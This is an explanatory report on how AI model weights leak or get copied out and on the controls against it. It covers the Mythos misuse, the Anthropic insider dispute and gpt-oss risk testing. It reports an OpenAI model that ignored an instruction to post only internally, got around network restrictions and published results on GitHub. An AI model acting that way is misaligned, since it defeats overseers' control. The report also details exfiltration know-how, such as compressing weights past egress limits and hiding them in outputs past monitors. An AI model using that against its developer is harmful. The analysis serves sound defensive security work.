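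The developer can also share less, such as one checkpoint instead of several, or an old or small model instead of its best. The Miqu leak did Mistral little harm, partly because the company had already moved on to newer models. All four sizes of Meta's LLaMA leaked, though some of the researchers given access could perhaps have done their work with the smallest. Sharing less is harder when an organisation is testing whether a model is dangerous, because it needs the most capable version, possibly with its refusals removed, and a leak of that version would do the developer the most harm.

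The developer can also give the recipient a machine that runs the model without revealing the weights. The developer encrypts the files and releases the key only after the machine's processor has proved that it is running approved software. The processor then decrypts the weights inside protected memory, which the recipient's staff cannot read by ordinary means. They can submit prompts and see the answers, but copying the disk would give them only encrypted data. However, the recipient has physical possession of the machine and plenty of time to attack it. Researchers who want to inspect or retrain the weights may also be unable to use such a machine.

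Some researchers have also proposed locked circuits that run a model properly only in a particular configuration. Others use cryptography to compute on data without revealing the weights or the user's input. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* that the cryptographic methods have firmer mathematical foundations but are orders of magnitude slower than running a model normally, which makes them too slow for large language models at scale.

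The simplest alternative to giving customers a copy is hosted access. The customer never receives the weights, so its employees can't leak them. This suits a company that only wants the model's answers. It works less well for a laboratory that studies the weights, or for a hospital that isn't allowed to send patient data outside. All users also depend on the developer to keep the service running.

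### Cloud companies as recipients

Many closed models run on the servers of large cloud companies. Customers get hosted access, while the cloud company's machines store the weights and must be able to use them. Whether the company is a full recipient of the weights depends on the arrangement. It may hold a copy that some of its staff can read, or it may hold only encrypted files whose keys the developer controls. The contracts and detailed security designs are generally private, so outsiders often cannot tell which arrangement protects a particular model.

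A developer needs only a few cloud partners, and they have large security teams and a lot of business to lose, so both *n* and *p* should be low. But one cloud company may keep copies in many data centres, and its administrators may have wide powers over the machines, so counting it as a single recipient could understate the risk. Contracts alone would be a weak safeguard for a copy of a developer's best model, so the developer could reasonably treat the relevant parts of a cloud company as an extension of its own systems, with the same limits on who can read the weights and how much data can leave.

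### Releasing altered weights

Some researchers have looked for a way to let people run a model on their own machines without giving them the original weights. The developer would transform the weights before release so that the altered version gives the same answers but nobody can recover the originals. If this worked, customers could keep their data private and the developer would keep control of the original weights.

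One prominent scheme, TaylorMLP, also makes the altered model slower, typically by up to eight times. This discourages heavy use and lets the developer reserve the fast version for paying customers. Its inventors also claimed that nobody could feasibly retrain the released model. Yang and colleagues tested the scheme and found that it does not protect the original weights.

In certain layers of a language model, the model passes each number through a fixed curve, the activation function, then multiplies the result by a weight. TaylorMLP replaces the curve with a Taylor series, which approximates it near a chosen point by adding up terms based on the curve's slope, the rate at which the slope changes, and so on. The developer multiplies the weight into the coefficient of every term and publishes only the resulting coefficients. Using more terms matches the original model more closely but takes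 longer to compute.

The method is weak because it hides the same weight in several coefficients. If an attacker divides one coefficient by another, the weight cancels out and leaves an equation with one unknown. That unknown is the point at which the developer expanded the curve. Since the curve is public, a computer can solve for the point and then for the weight.

In a made-up example, the curve is *f*(*x*) = *x*³, the hidden weight is 5 and the hidden point is 2. The first coefficient is the weight times the first derivative, 5 × 3 × 2² = 60. The second is the weight times half the second derivative, 5 × (6 × 2)/2 = 30. The attacker sees only 60 and 30. Doubling the second coefficient gives 60, the same as the first, and both are now a derivative times the same weight, so the ratio of the two derivatives is 1. For this curve the ratio is 3*x*²/(6*x*), or *x*/2, so *x* is 2. The first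 derivative there is 12, and 60 divided by 12 gives the weight, 5. Real activation functions need a numerical solver, but the method is the same.

Yang and colleagues tried the attack on six models from the OPT and Llama 2 families, with between 125 million and 13 billion weights. They recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the weights that TaylorMLP had altered, counting a weight as recovered if their value was within 1% of the original. The few failures came from rounding errors. The attack on the largest model took less than ten minutes on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor, and they estimated that the computing cost no more than $0.22.

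The models were small by current standards, but larger size alone would offer little protection. The work grows in proportion to the number of weights, so at the same rate, recovering a trillion altered weights would cost about $80. The result applies to one scheme, and a better design might resist attack. Yang and colleagues want future designers to state exactly what an attacker should be unable to do, prove it from accepted mathematical assumptions and then invite attacks. They also warn that a developer cannot easily switch schemes after a release. If someone breaks the scheme later, the copies already in circulation are exposed.

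Even with a perfect scheme of this kind, a recipient could still post the altered files without permission. Anyone who downloaded them could run the model, though more slowly, without the developer's filters or monitoring, and could use its answers to train a faster imitation. The schemes are mainly meant to protect the developer's ownership of the original weights. A developer worried about misuse would also need to tie the altered files to particular hardware or keep them on its own servers.

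### Misuse of access to Claude Mythos Preview

The unauthorised use of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was a failure of hosted access rather than a leak of weights. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg's source supported the story with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

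One member of the group worked for a contractor of Anthropic and already had some access to its services. The group then guessed the model's online address from the naming pattern of earlier models, which they knew from data that hackers had stolen from Mercor, a company that supplies people to help train AI. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* explains that the Mercor hackers had got in through LiteLLM, a third-party open-source tool. Anthropic had chosen its 40 companies carefully, but the group got in through a contractor and with information from a second supplier, neither of which would have appeared in a count of approved recipients.

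The group reportedly asked the model only for harmless things, such as simple websites, to avoid attracting Anthropic's attention. Tom's Hardware adds that the group may also have reached other unreleased models. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

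Several reports, including Quiroz-Gutierrez's, called this a leak, but they describe people sending requests to a model on someone else's servers. None of them reports that the group obtained the weights. Lindner took the incident as a sign that China had already breached the model too, but this was a guess, and using a model is much easier than copying its files.

Because the weights stayed on the servers, Anthropic could end the misuse, once it noticed, by closing the contractor's account or moving the model. But the group reportedly still had access when the story was published, two weeks after the announcement. VKTR reported that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group gained access or whether it had removed that access. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation since.

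Anthropic did withdraw access to other models two months later, for a different reason. By late May about 200 organisations in 15 countries had joined its Mythos programme, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic received the order at 5.21 pm and announced the same day that it had to disable both models for all its customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). If those customers had held the weights, Anthropic could only have asked them to stop using the models and delete their copies, and any customer that refused would still have had a working copy.

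## Copying weights out of the developer's systems

Someone who wants to publish weights from the developer's own systems must first get them past any controls the developer has installed, whereas a recipient who leaks a model already has the files. Most of these controls work the same way whether the person plans to publish the copy or hide it. It matters more whether the person is an intruder, who has to break in, or an insider, who already has authorised access to the systems.

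### Known cases

There is no publicly confirmed case of a closed frontier model's weights becoming public this way. RAND wrote in 2024 that one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly in "at least one known case (and arguably two)", but it meant the LLaMA and Mistral leaks, in which the files came from outsiders who had been given a copy. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that weights haven't been secretly stolen. It is stronger evidence that they haven't been published, because people would quickly notice a leading closed model that anyone could download. It doesn't show that the controls work, since perhaps nobody with access has tried.

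A recent prosecution suggests that insiders at frontier developers may act against their employer. In October 2026, US federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. A court filing alleges that he used an AI tool meant for staff to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. He was also often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted to hire him for an AI startup there. These allegations concern a recorder and documents, not weights. If they are true, the motive looks more like espionage than a wish to publish.

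NDTV also reports that OpenAI staff had been complaining about security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Five people familiar with the matter said that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. These details may include a model's architecture, which someone with the weights also needs, but they are not the weights themselves. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company invests heavily in protecting against insiders, criminals and states. One person said that in August a senior executive had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on security infrastructure.

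An intruder has to enter the network, find the weights, gain permission to read them and send them out without being noticed. An employee who works with the weights only has to do the last of these. But the employer knows who its employees are, and one who is caught may lose their career or go to prison, while an intruder in another country may face no consequences. Controls that make people identifiable should therefore deter insiders more than intruders.

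### Levels of security

RAND grades a developer's security by the strongest attacker the developer can probably stop. The table follows the summary of RAND's five security levels in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025).

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Most professionals who make a moderate effort or are not after this developer in particular |
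| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the institutions most capable of hacking |
| SL5 | Most operations to which the very best of those institutions give top priority |

SL5 is more tentative than the other levels because a developer at SL5 could only "plausibly" claim to stop such operations. In 2024 RAND considered it infeasible to protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable attackers, and thought developing the necessary measures might take around five years.

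SL3 is probably the most important level for preventing unauthorised release, since states rarely have reason to publish what they steal. A developer that could reliably stop insiders and criminals would prevent many of the most likely releases, even if a determined state could still steal the weights and its copy might later leak.

The levels are based on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, but only two were specialists in insider threats. Its account of what outside hackers can do may therefore be better informed than its account of what employees might do.

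The glossary in Zacherl's edition of the EU's Code of Practice defines a "non-state external threat" as a group roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The group already has major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target. The Code treats insider threats separately because an employee needs neither the money nor the time.

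### Keeping track of copies and people

Developers can only protect the copies they know about. Under Appendix 4 of the Code, signatories keep a secure internal registry of every device and location that stores the weights of an unreleased model. The registry doesn't prevent copying by itself, but the security team can use it to decide where to put other controls against both intruders and insiders. It may also help them find a forgotten copy on an unmonitored test machine. The registry won't include copies that someone made without recording them, so the team also has to search for unlisted files.

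RAND recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems with restricted access. This gives an intruder fewer places to attack and an insider fewer places to work unobserved. It is harder for a company that serves its model from many data centres, because each one needs the weights to answer requests.

Reducing the number of people who can read the weights also helps prevent both leaks and theft. As with recipients, cutting the number from 200 to 20 lowers a small risk of a leak by about 90%, and it leaves an intruder fewer accounts that give access to the weights. Under the Code, signatories authorise each person and program that can reach the weights through an interface, require more than one proof of identity, and check the list at least every six months, which catches researchers who still have access after changing teams.

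Restricting access to the weights need not stop people from doing their jobs. RAND points out that most uses of a model don't require someone to read the full weights freely. A researcher may only need to send prompts, run an experiment or inspect some of the numbers inside the model. An interface can allow these operations while blocking export of the weights file. This protects against both a researcher who tries to copy the weights and an intruder who takes over the researcher's account. But whoever maintains the interface may be able to get around it.

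The Code requires background checks for employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights, and for those with access to the systems that control these permissions. A check can reveal a false identity, a criminal record or an undisclosed link to a foreign government. It is much less useful against an honest employee who comes to believe, after being hired, that the model should be public. The Code also provides for periodic "personnel integrity testing" and for training staff to recognise and report insider threats, both of which continue after hiring.

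Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, claims that AI companies do little vetting of their staff compared with defence contractors. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that he also said he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside both companies. The article gives no evidence of the spies. Coxon is better placed to comment on vetting, since he went through the hiring process at both companies, though they may have made checks without telling him.

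A developer can also give unhappy staff ways to expose a danger without taking the weights. Under the Code, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks are protected from retaliation. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic promises staff a way to report breaches of the policy anonymously. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. These channels won't satisfy someone whose complaint is that the model is closed.

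### Approval, encryption and alerts

Multi-party authorisation stops anyone from copying the weights alone. An engineer who wants to copy a checkpoint has to submit a request, and the system keeps the files locked until a colleague approves it from a separate account. This works against a lone insider and against an intruder who has stolen a single account. It fails if two insiders work together or if the colleague approves every request without reading it. It also fails if an administrator can switch the rule off, so changes to the approval system have to need a colleague's approval too.

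Anthropic said that its current security protections, activated in May 2025, included two-party authorisation for access to weights. Appendix 4 of the Code doesn't mention such a rule, although one would address both malicious and careless insiders. A signatory could follow every measure in the appendix and still let one authorised engineer export a model alone.

The Code calls for weights to be encrypted in storage and in transit with at least 256-bit strength, and for the keys to be kept on a dedicated security chip. An intruder who copies the storage system, or a technician who steals a disk, then can't read the data. Encryption does little against employees who are authorised to decrypt the weights for their work, or against intruders who take over those employees' accounts.

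Encrypted weights have to be decrypted before a processor can use them. Under the Code, they should be decrypted only for legitimate use and only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Signatories should also use confidential computing "as appropriate". With this method, described earlier for recipients' machines, only an approved program can use the decrypted weights. It protects the weights from an intruder who has taken control of the operating system and from a cloud company's administrators, but not from someone who can change the approved program so that it copies the weights out. That program therefore needs careful review, and every change to it needs a second person's approval.

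RAND found a strong industry consensus for confidential computing, but considered it harder to introduce than its other urgent recommendations, most of which developers could carry out within about a year. People with physical access to a machine can also attack the hardware, so the Code restricts data centre entry to staff who need it and requires regular inspections for unauthorised people and devices.

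Alerts are useful when other controls have failed. Signatories to the Code set up alerts that go off when someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage, and keep a security team to respond to suspicious activity. A two-terabyte transfer of weights is easier to notice than the transfer of a stolen password list. Alerts work against both intruders and insiders, but only if someone can act before the transfer finishes. An insider may also know which transfers set off alerts and which ones the security team ignores.

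By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI. This might catch an engineer who spends several weeks opening checkpoints unrelated to their project before copying one. But the records would be sensitive, and the people who run the monitoring would be insiders with unusually wide access.

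If the insider is an AI model, background checks and the fear of prison are irrelevant. The Code requires signatories to run models in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a model's code can reach. The other technical controls still apply, such as encrypting the weights with a key the model lacks and requiring a human colleague to approve transfers.

### The arithmetic of an egress limit

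An egress limit caps the amount of data that can leave the systems holding the weights. It doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so it works against an intruder with a new method or an insider who sends the files over the network. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary egress limits. RAND suggests building the limits into the physical connections between networks, so that nobody could lift them by changing a software setting.

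The time needed to move a model is its size divided by the daily limit on outgoing data. At an illustrative limit of 100 gigabytes a day, an attacker who uses the whole allowance needs 20 days to send out a two-terabyte model with one trillion weights.

Compression makes the limit less effective. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that attackers could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality. Its detection model assumes that the attack has a fixed chance *p* of being noticed each day, so an attacker whose transfer takes *T* days finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. The table uses an invented *p* of 5%.

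| Compression | Data to move | Time at 100 GB a day | Chance of finishing unnoticed at 100 GB a day | Time at 10 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 GB | 20 days | 36% | 200 days |
| 16 times | 125 GB | 1.25 days | 94% | 12.5 days |
| 100 times | 20 GB | 4.8 hours | 99% | 2 days |

Without compression, the defender has almost three weeks to notice the transfer and probably will. At the highest compression factor, the transfer could finish overnight while the security team is away. A developer that sets its limit by the size of the original file may therefore greatly overestimate how long it has to detect the transfer.

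The evidence is stronger for the lower factor. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights about 16 times, and it lost only 1.6% in accuracy on a widely used test of knowledge. Their case for much higher factors relies partly on how closely the compressed weights of larger models matched the originals, which is less direct evidence than testing what the recovered models could do. They found signs that larger models are easier to compress, which would make frontier models' weights easier to copy out, but they did not test a model with close to a trillion weights. Developers would be prudent to plan for a factor of 16 and check whether their defences would hold at 100.

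The developer could lower the limit, but it would have to allow only 1 gigabyte a day to make the attacker wait 20 days even with 100-fold compression. Whether it can do so depends on what the system is for. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user of a text service receives ten 500-word pages a day, or about 30 kilobytes at six bytes per word. A limit of 100 gigabytes would cover about 3.3 million such users, but 1 gigabyte would cover only 33,000. A popular service therefore needs a high limit, especially if it produces images, speech or video, which take up far more space.

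Systems that only store checkpoints or run internal experiments have less need to send out large amounts of data, so their limits on outgoing data can be much tighter. They also hold some of the most sensitive files, such as unreleased models and versions without refusal training. Separating these systems from the ones that serve customers would let a developer set a strict limit where it is most useful.

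A network limit does not stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. Brown and colleagues exclude this case from their calculations by assuming that the attacker is not physically present. Even without compression, two terabytes fit on a portable drive, so developers also need physical searches and rules on removable media. They must also protect the limit from the engineers who manage it, since one of them could raise it for a night.

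Brown and colleagues also tested making weights harder to compress and locate. They were most impressed by forensic watermarks, which require few resources but help identify a copy only after it has left the developer's systems.

### Checking answers as they leave

A server that answers customers has to send out a lot of data, so even with a well-chosen egress limit, an attacker who has taken over the server could still send out weights hidden in the model's ordinary answers. Inference verification is meant to prevent this by checking whether the model produced the answers that are leaving the server.

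Language models choose each token partly at random, but the randomness comes from a starting number called a seed. With the same model, prompt and seed, a second computer should produce nearly the same tokens. Rinberg and colleagues propose that a separate server take answers from the main one and run the model again. For each token, it estimates how likely an uncompromised server would have been to produce it. Different chips and programs round numbers slightly differently, so the two servers' outputs will sometimes differ even when nothing is wrong. The method measures how much difference is normal and flags answers that exceed it.

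Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because a model writes an answer one token at a time but can process a finished one in a single pass, typically at three to ten times the speed. The checking server can also run on simpler and more isolated equipment, because no customer is waiting for it. Stronger methods can prove mathematically that the computation was correct, but for models of the Llama 2 generation they need hundreds to thousands of seconds per token.

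Rinberg and colleagues tested their scheme on four open-weight models with between 3 billion and 30 billion weights. On the largest, an attacker who wanted to stay undetected could use less than 0.5% of the outgoing data. This slows the attacker by a factor of more than 200, so copying a one-terabyte model from a system that sends out about a terabyte each day would take more than 200 days instead of roughly one.

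A delay of 200 days, or about six and a half months, could make a stolen model much less valuable. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, so an open model of similar ability might be available to download by the time the attacker had a complete copy. Compression would shorten the delay. If the attacker could shrink the model by a factor of 16, 200 days would become 12.5, and with a factor of 100 it would become two. Nobody has tested the two techniques against each other on the same model, but the figures suggest that a developer would need verification as well as a strict limit.

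False alarms could also be a problem. Rinberg and colleagues give a rate below 1 in 100 in the abstract, but 1 in 10,000 in the introduction. For every million items checked, the first rate would produce fewer than 10,000 false alarms and the second about 100. A security team could investigate 100, but it would probably start ignoring alarms if there were close to 10,000. Some alarms would be useful even without an attacker, because the scheme also detects software faults that change the model's answers.

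The scheme assumes that the attacker controls the main server but not the one that does the checking. The checking server also needs the weights, so the developer has another copy to protect. The scheme works against an intruder or insider who has taken over a serving machine, but not against someone who steals a backup or an employee who can read the files in storage. It also offers no defence against a model that reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour.

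Frontier models are far larger than the ones in the test, and no developer appears to have announced that it uses this method in its main service. Anthropic may be moving towards doing so, since one of the paper's authors works there and the company lists "provable inference" as one of its two long-term security research projects. In May 2026 Anthropic said that, after early discussions, it doubted that completely isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, which makes controls for connected systems more important.

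### The dispute over Anthropic's insiders

Anthropic calls its sets of protections AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and applies ASL-3 to its most powerful models. Until 14 May 2025, the ASL-3 security standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy that day. According to its note on the update, the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

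The policy used "sophisticated" in an unusual sense, for insiders who had standing access to systems that process weights or who could request temporary access. An inexperienced engineer with the right permissions therefore counted as sophisticated, and a brilliant hacker in a department without such access counted as a "basic" risk. Anthropic may well have had controls against sophisticated insiders, the employees best placed to publish the weights, but it did not commit to being highly protected against them.

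Anthropic gave its reasons in the change log, which still appears in its current policy. It said the danger at this level was that many people would gain access to a model without safeguards and some would use it to make weapons. Anthropic thought this was more likely to result from a "universal jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that defeats the safeguards in general, than from theft. It added that relatively few employees might be capable of stealing a model, so they did not significantly affect the risk.

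This argument works better for theft than for publication. An employee who posts the weights gives large numbers of people a model whose safeguards they can remove, which is the outcome Anthropic was worried about. The developer also can't recall published weights, whereas it can fix a jailbreak once it finds out about it. Anthropic could reply that such an employee is very unlikely to appear in a small, vetted group. That may be true, but keeping the group small only makes a leak less likely and doesn't reduce the harm it would do.

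The public dispute was about a different group, the staff of cloud companies. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025), posted on the forum LessWrong in November, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, which promised strong protection against "corporate espionage teams". Claude's weights were in many data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of those companies ordered a team to take them, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and could extract the weights without too much difficulty.

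Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said the policy didn't cover the scenario. He doubted such companies had teams for stealing from partners, or that their executives would agree to it.

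Much therefore depended on whether someone at a cloud company can be an "insider" at Anthropic. Karnofsky thought so, at least for people with authorised access, because they are hard to defend against for the same reasons as employees. He cited the US government's cybersecurity agency in support. Habryka answered that everyone he had asked took the word to mean people who work at Anthropic. He thought the broader reading would raise the number of excluded people from perhaps 50–100 to 2,000–3,000. Karnofsky did not believe thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

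They were partly counting different people. The policy defined a sophisticated insider as someone with access to a system that processes weights. A technician who can open a server cabinet has that access but isn't authorised to read the weights. Habryka seems right that the wording was unclear, and Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification or revision. Habryka's claim that a cloud company could extract the weights is harder to assess. He had no inside knowledge of the arrangements, and inferred the claim from the general difficulty of protecting hardware and from a paper in which Anthropic recommended stronger measures. He estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year.

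A cloud company that stole a competitor's model would almost certainly keep it secret. The risk of unauthorised release comes more from the company's technicians than from its executives, because a technician might post the files for personal reasons. But that technician would have to defeat the encryption and the alerts without the company's help.

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old version tied each capability level to required protections, and that the company promised to pause development if it could not put them in place in time. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. In the 8 July 2026 edition, Anthropic says it found specific lists of controls for future levels "overly rigid" and commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3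 protections. The rewrite does not resolve the argument about the word "insider".

Anthropic's current policy contains a much stronger standard for insiders, but only as a recommendation for the industry. Once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams, Anthropic thinks developers should be able to show that even malicious employees "with maximal levels of access" could not do much more to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require strict internal limits and monitoring for everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot promise to meet this standard if its competitors do not.

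Besides the monitoring it wants by January 2027, Anthropic aims to complete most of a list of security improvements by July 2027, including better protection of its weights. It published only an outline of the list, to avoid helping attackers. Anthropic says its roadmap goals may change. In May 2026, it moved the deadline for the first phase of its long-term security research from that month to the end of September so that it could work on these improvements first.

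## Publication by mistake or without approval

A developer that publishes the weights of some of its models has to make exceptions to the controls that keep its other weights private. It gives certain staff permission to read the files, an account on a site such as Hugging Face, and a way to send out large amounts of data. Even if they use this access as intended, they can publish the wrong files, publish too early, or rely on an approval from someone who had no authority to give it.

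An egress limit does little to prevent a mistaken or unapproved release. The larger of the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released with open weights in August 2025, takes up about 65 gigabytes, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). With a limit of 100 gigabytes a day, it could be uploaded in under 16 hours, and a developer would presumably raise the limit for a planned release anyway. Alerts on large transfers would go off for every legitimate release, so staff would learn to dismiss them. Internal access controls reduce the number of people who can reach unreleased weights, but they don't stop an authorised person from publishing the wrong ones.

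### A missed safety test at Microsoft

In April 2024 a Microsoft research team in Beijing that called itself WizardLM published WizardLM-2, a family of three language models, and withdrew it within hours. The team linked to the weights under Microsoft's own Hugging Face account and said the largest was the best open model in its internal tests on highly complex tasks. The models are now obsolete, but developers could still easily make the same mistake.

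The researchers apologised on X, in a post that Android Authority reproduced. They said they had not released a model for months, were unfamiliar with the new release process, and had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxicity (abusive or otherwise harmful output). Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* quotes a report by The Information in which an employee said Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board had to approve every model before publication. The board tested whether models could carry out harmful tasks, such as creating violent or disturbing content.

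Microsoft had described the board as a joint body with OpenAI whose processes the two companies established in 2021. But the researchers could upload the model whether or not the board had seen it, so the rule worked only if they remembered it.

404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the weights and uploaded them again to GitHub and Hugging Face. Microsoft declined to comment. The harm was probably small, since the missing test was for offensive output and the model might have passed it. The release was still unauthorised, because the company's rules required the test and nobody had run it.

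### A dispute between partners

Several organisations helped develop Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* said that Patrick Esser of the company Runway and Robin Rombach of the university LMU Munich had led the work, with support from Stability's team and two research communities. In October of that year, Runway published version 1.5 on Hugging Face, and Stability asked the site to remove it.

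Hugging Face employee julien-c wrote in *Legal issue(s)*, a public thread on the model's page, that Stability had called Runway's upload a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face didn't know what the two companies had agreed, so it flagged the model as disputed and asked both to explain themselves in public. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach and that the original model was under an open licence. He also thanked Stability for "the compute donation". Stability's lawyers then withdrew the takedown request.

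Some users in the thread argued that the open licence settled the matter, because it let anyone distribute models derived from the earlier versions. The licence may answer the copyright question, but it doesn't show whether the partners had agreed to wait before publishing this version, and Runway's reply did not address that. Since Stability dropped its objection, it seems fairer to call this a disputed release than an unauthorised one.

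Technical controls at Stability could not have prevented the upload, because Runway had its own copy and account. Partners can reduce the risk by agreeing in writing, before training starts, who may publish each version and whose consent they need. They should not count on correcting a mistake later. Runway eventually took its page down, but a user uploaded a copy as an archive (ZXC172, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*).

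### Two incidents in 2026 that did not involve weights

On 31 March 2026 a security researcher, Chaofan Shou, found the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in a package that Anthropic itself had published. Software companies often distribute only the finished version of a program, which is hard for people to read. This package also contained a source map, a debugging file that links the finished version back to the original code. Within hours, people copied the code to multiple GitHub repositories, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026).

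*Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a file released by mistake exposed about 500,000 lines of code but no model weights. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said it was "not a security breach". Roy Paz, a researcher at LayerX Security, told Nolan that someone seemed to have taken a shortcut around the normal safeguards, but Anthropic denied this. If Anthropic is right, its safeguards worked as designed and still did not stop the file's release.

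Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said the cause was a "manual deploy step that should have been better automated", ITPro reported. He blamed the process rather than any individual, and said his team had improved the automation. But an early version of the same tool had exposed its source code in February 2025, and any changes Anthropic made after that did not prevent another incident 13 months later.

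An upload tool that publishes everything in a folder could release an unapproved checkpoint in the same way. A terabyte of weights would stand out in a package of ordinary software, but not in a release meant to contain them. Retraining a model to refuse requests, or to stop refusing them, normally leaves the number of weights unchanged, so the helpful-only version can have the same size, format and file names as the version the company meant to publish.

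In the other incident, an AI model did the publishing, rather than an employee. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model that the company was testing on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions to submit results on GitHub, and got around restrictions that should have kept it off the public internet.

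OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the new training method. Six later record-breaking entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that OpenAI disclosed the posting at least ten weeks after it happened.

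The model published a research result, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it tried to publish weights. But the failure resembles Microsoft's because both companies had told someone not to publish yet, or not to publish there, without making it impossible to publish without approval. Conflicting instructions are common in software work, and an AI agent that prepares releases may find a public project's upload instructions in the same folder as its employer's instruction not to publish.

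OpenAI suspended internal access to the model, then restored limited access after adding a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of a model's actions and can pause the session. This approach also suits releases, because copying a checkpoint to a new folder, creating a repository and changing its setting from private to public are all routine, and a check that evaluates each action separately might allow them all.

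### How OpenAI approved gpt-oss

A company can delay a release before approving it, as OpenAI did with its two gpt-oss models in the summer of 2025. OpenAI published them on 5 August and acknowledged in the model card that attackers could retrain them after release.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore tried to make the models harmful themselves before attackers could. They trained them as a skilled group might if it could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. Rewarding the larger model for complying with unsafe requests nearly eliminated its refusals, with little loss of general ability. They also trained it on biology, using a web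 browser, and on hacking challenges.

Testing only the released version of a model isn't enough. On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the ordinary version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After hostile fine-tuning, it scored higher than human experts. A company that had tested only the ordinary version could have wrongly taken the zero as evidence of safety.

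The altered model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It also scored lower than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on every internal biology test but one, where it led by one point. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" risk threshold, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the tests and concluded that even after the fine-tuning, gpt-oss did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in hacking.

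OpenAI also tested how much the release would add to what people could already download. In tests with SecureBio, the altered gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 model with a browser. Wallace and colleagues had not given the rival models the same hostile training, so the true difference is probably smaller. They concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of open models but would not substantially advance them.

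That kind of comparison can mislead if a company relies on it alone. Ten developers could each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, and each could truthfully say that it had added little risk. OpenAI's absolute threshold guards against this, as long as the company doesn't move it. The comparison also goes out of date quickly. Two of the rival models came out too late for the SecureBio tests, so a company that delays a release for several months may need to repeat the comparison.

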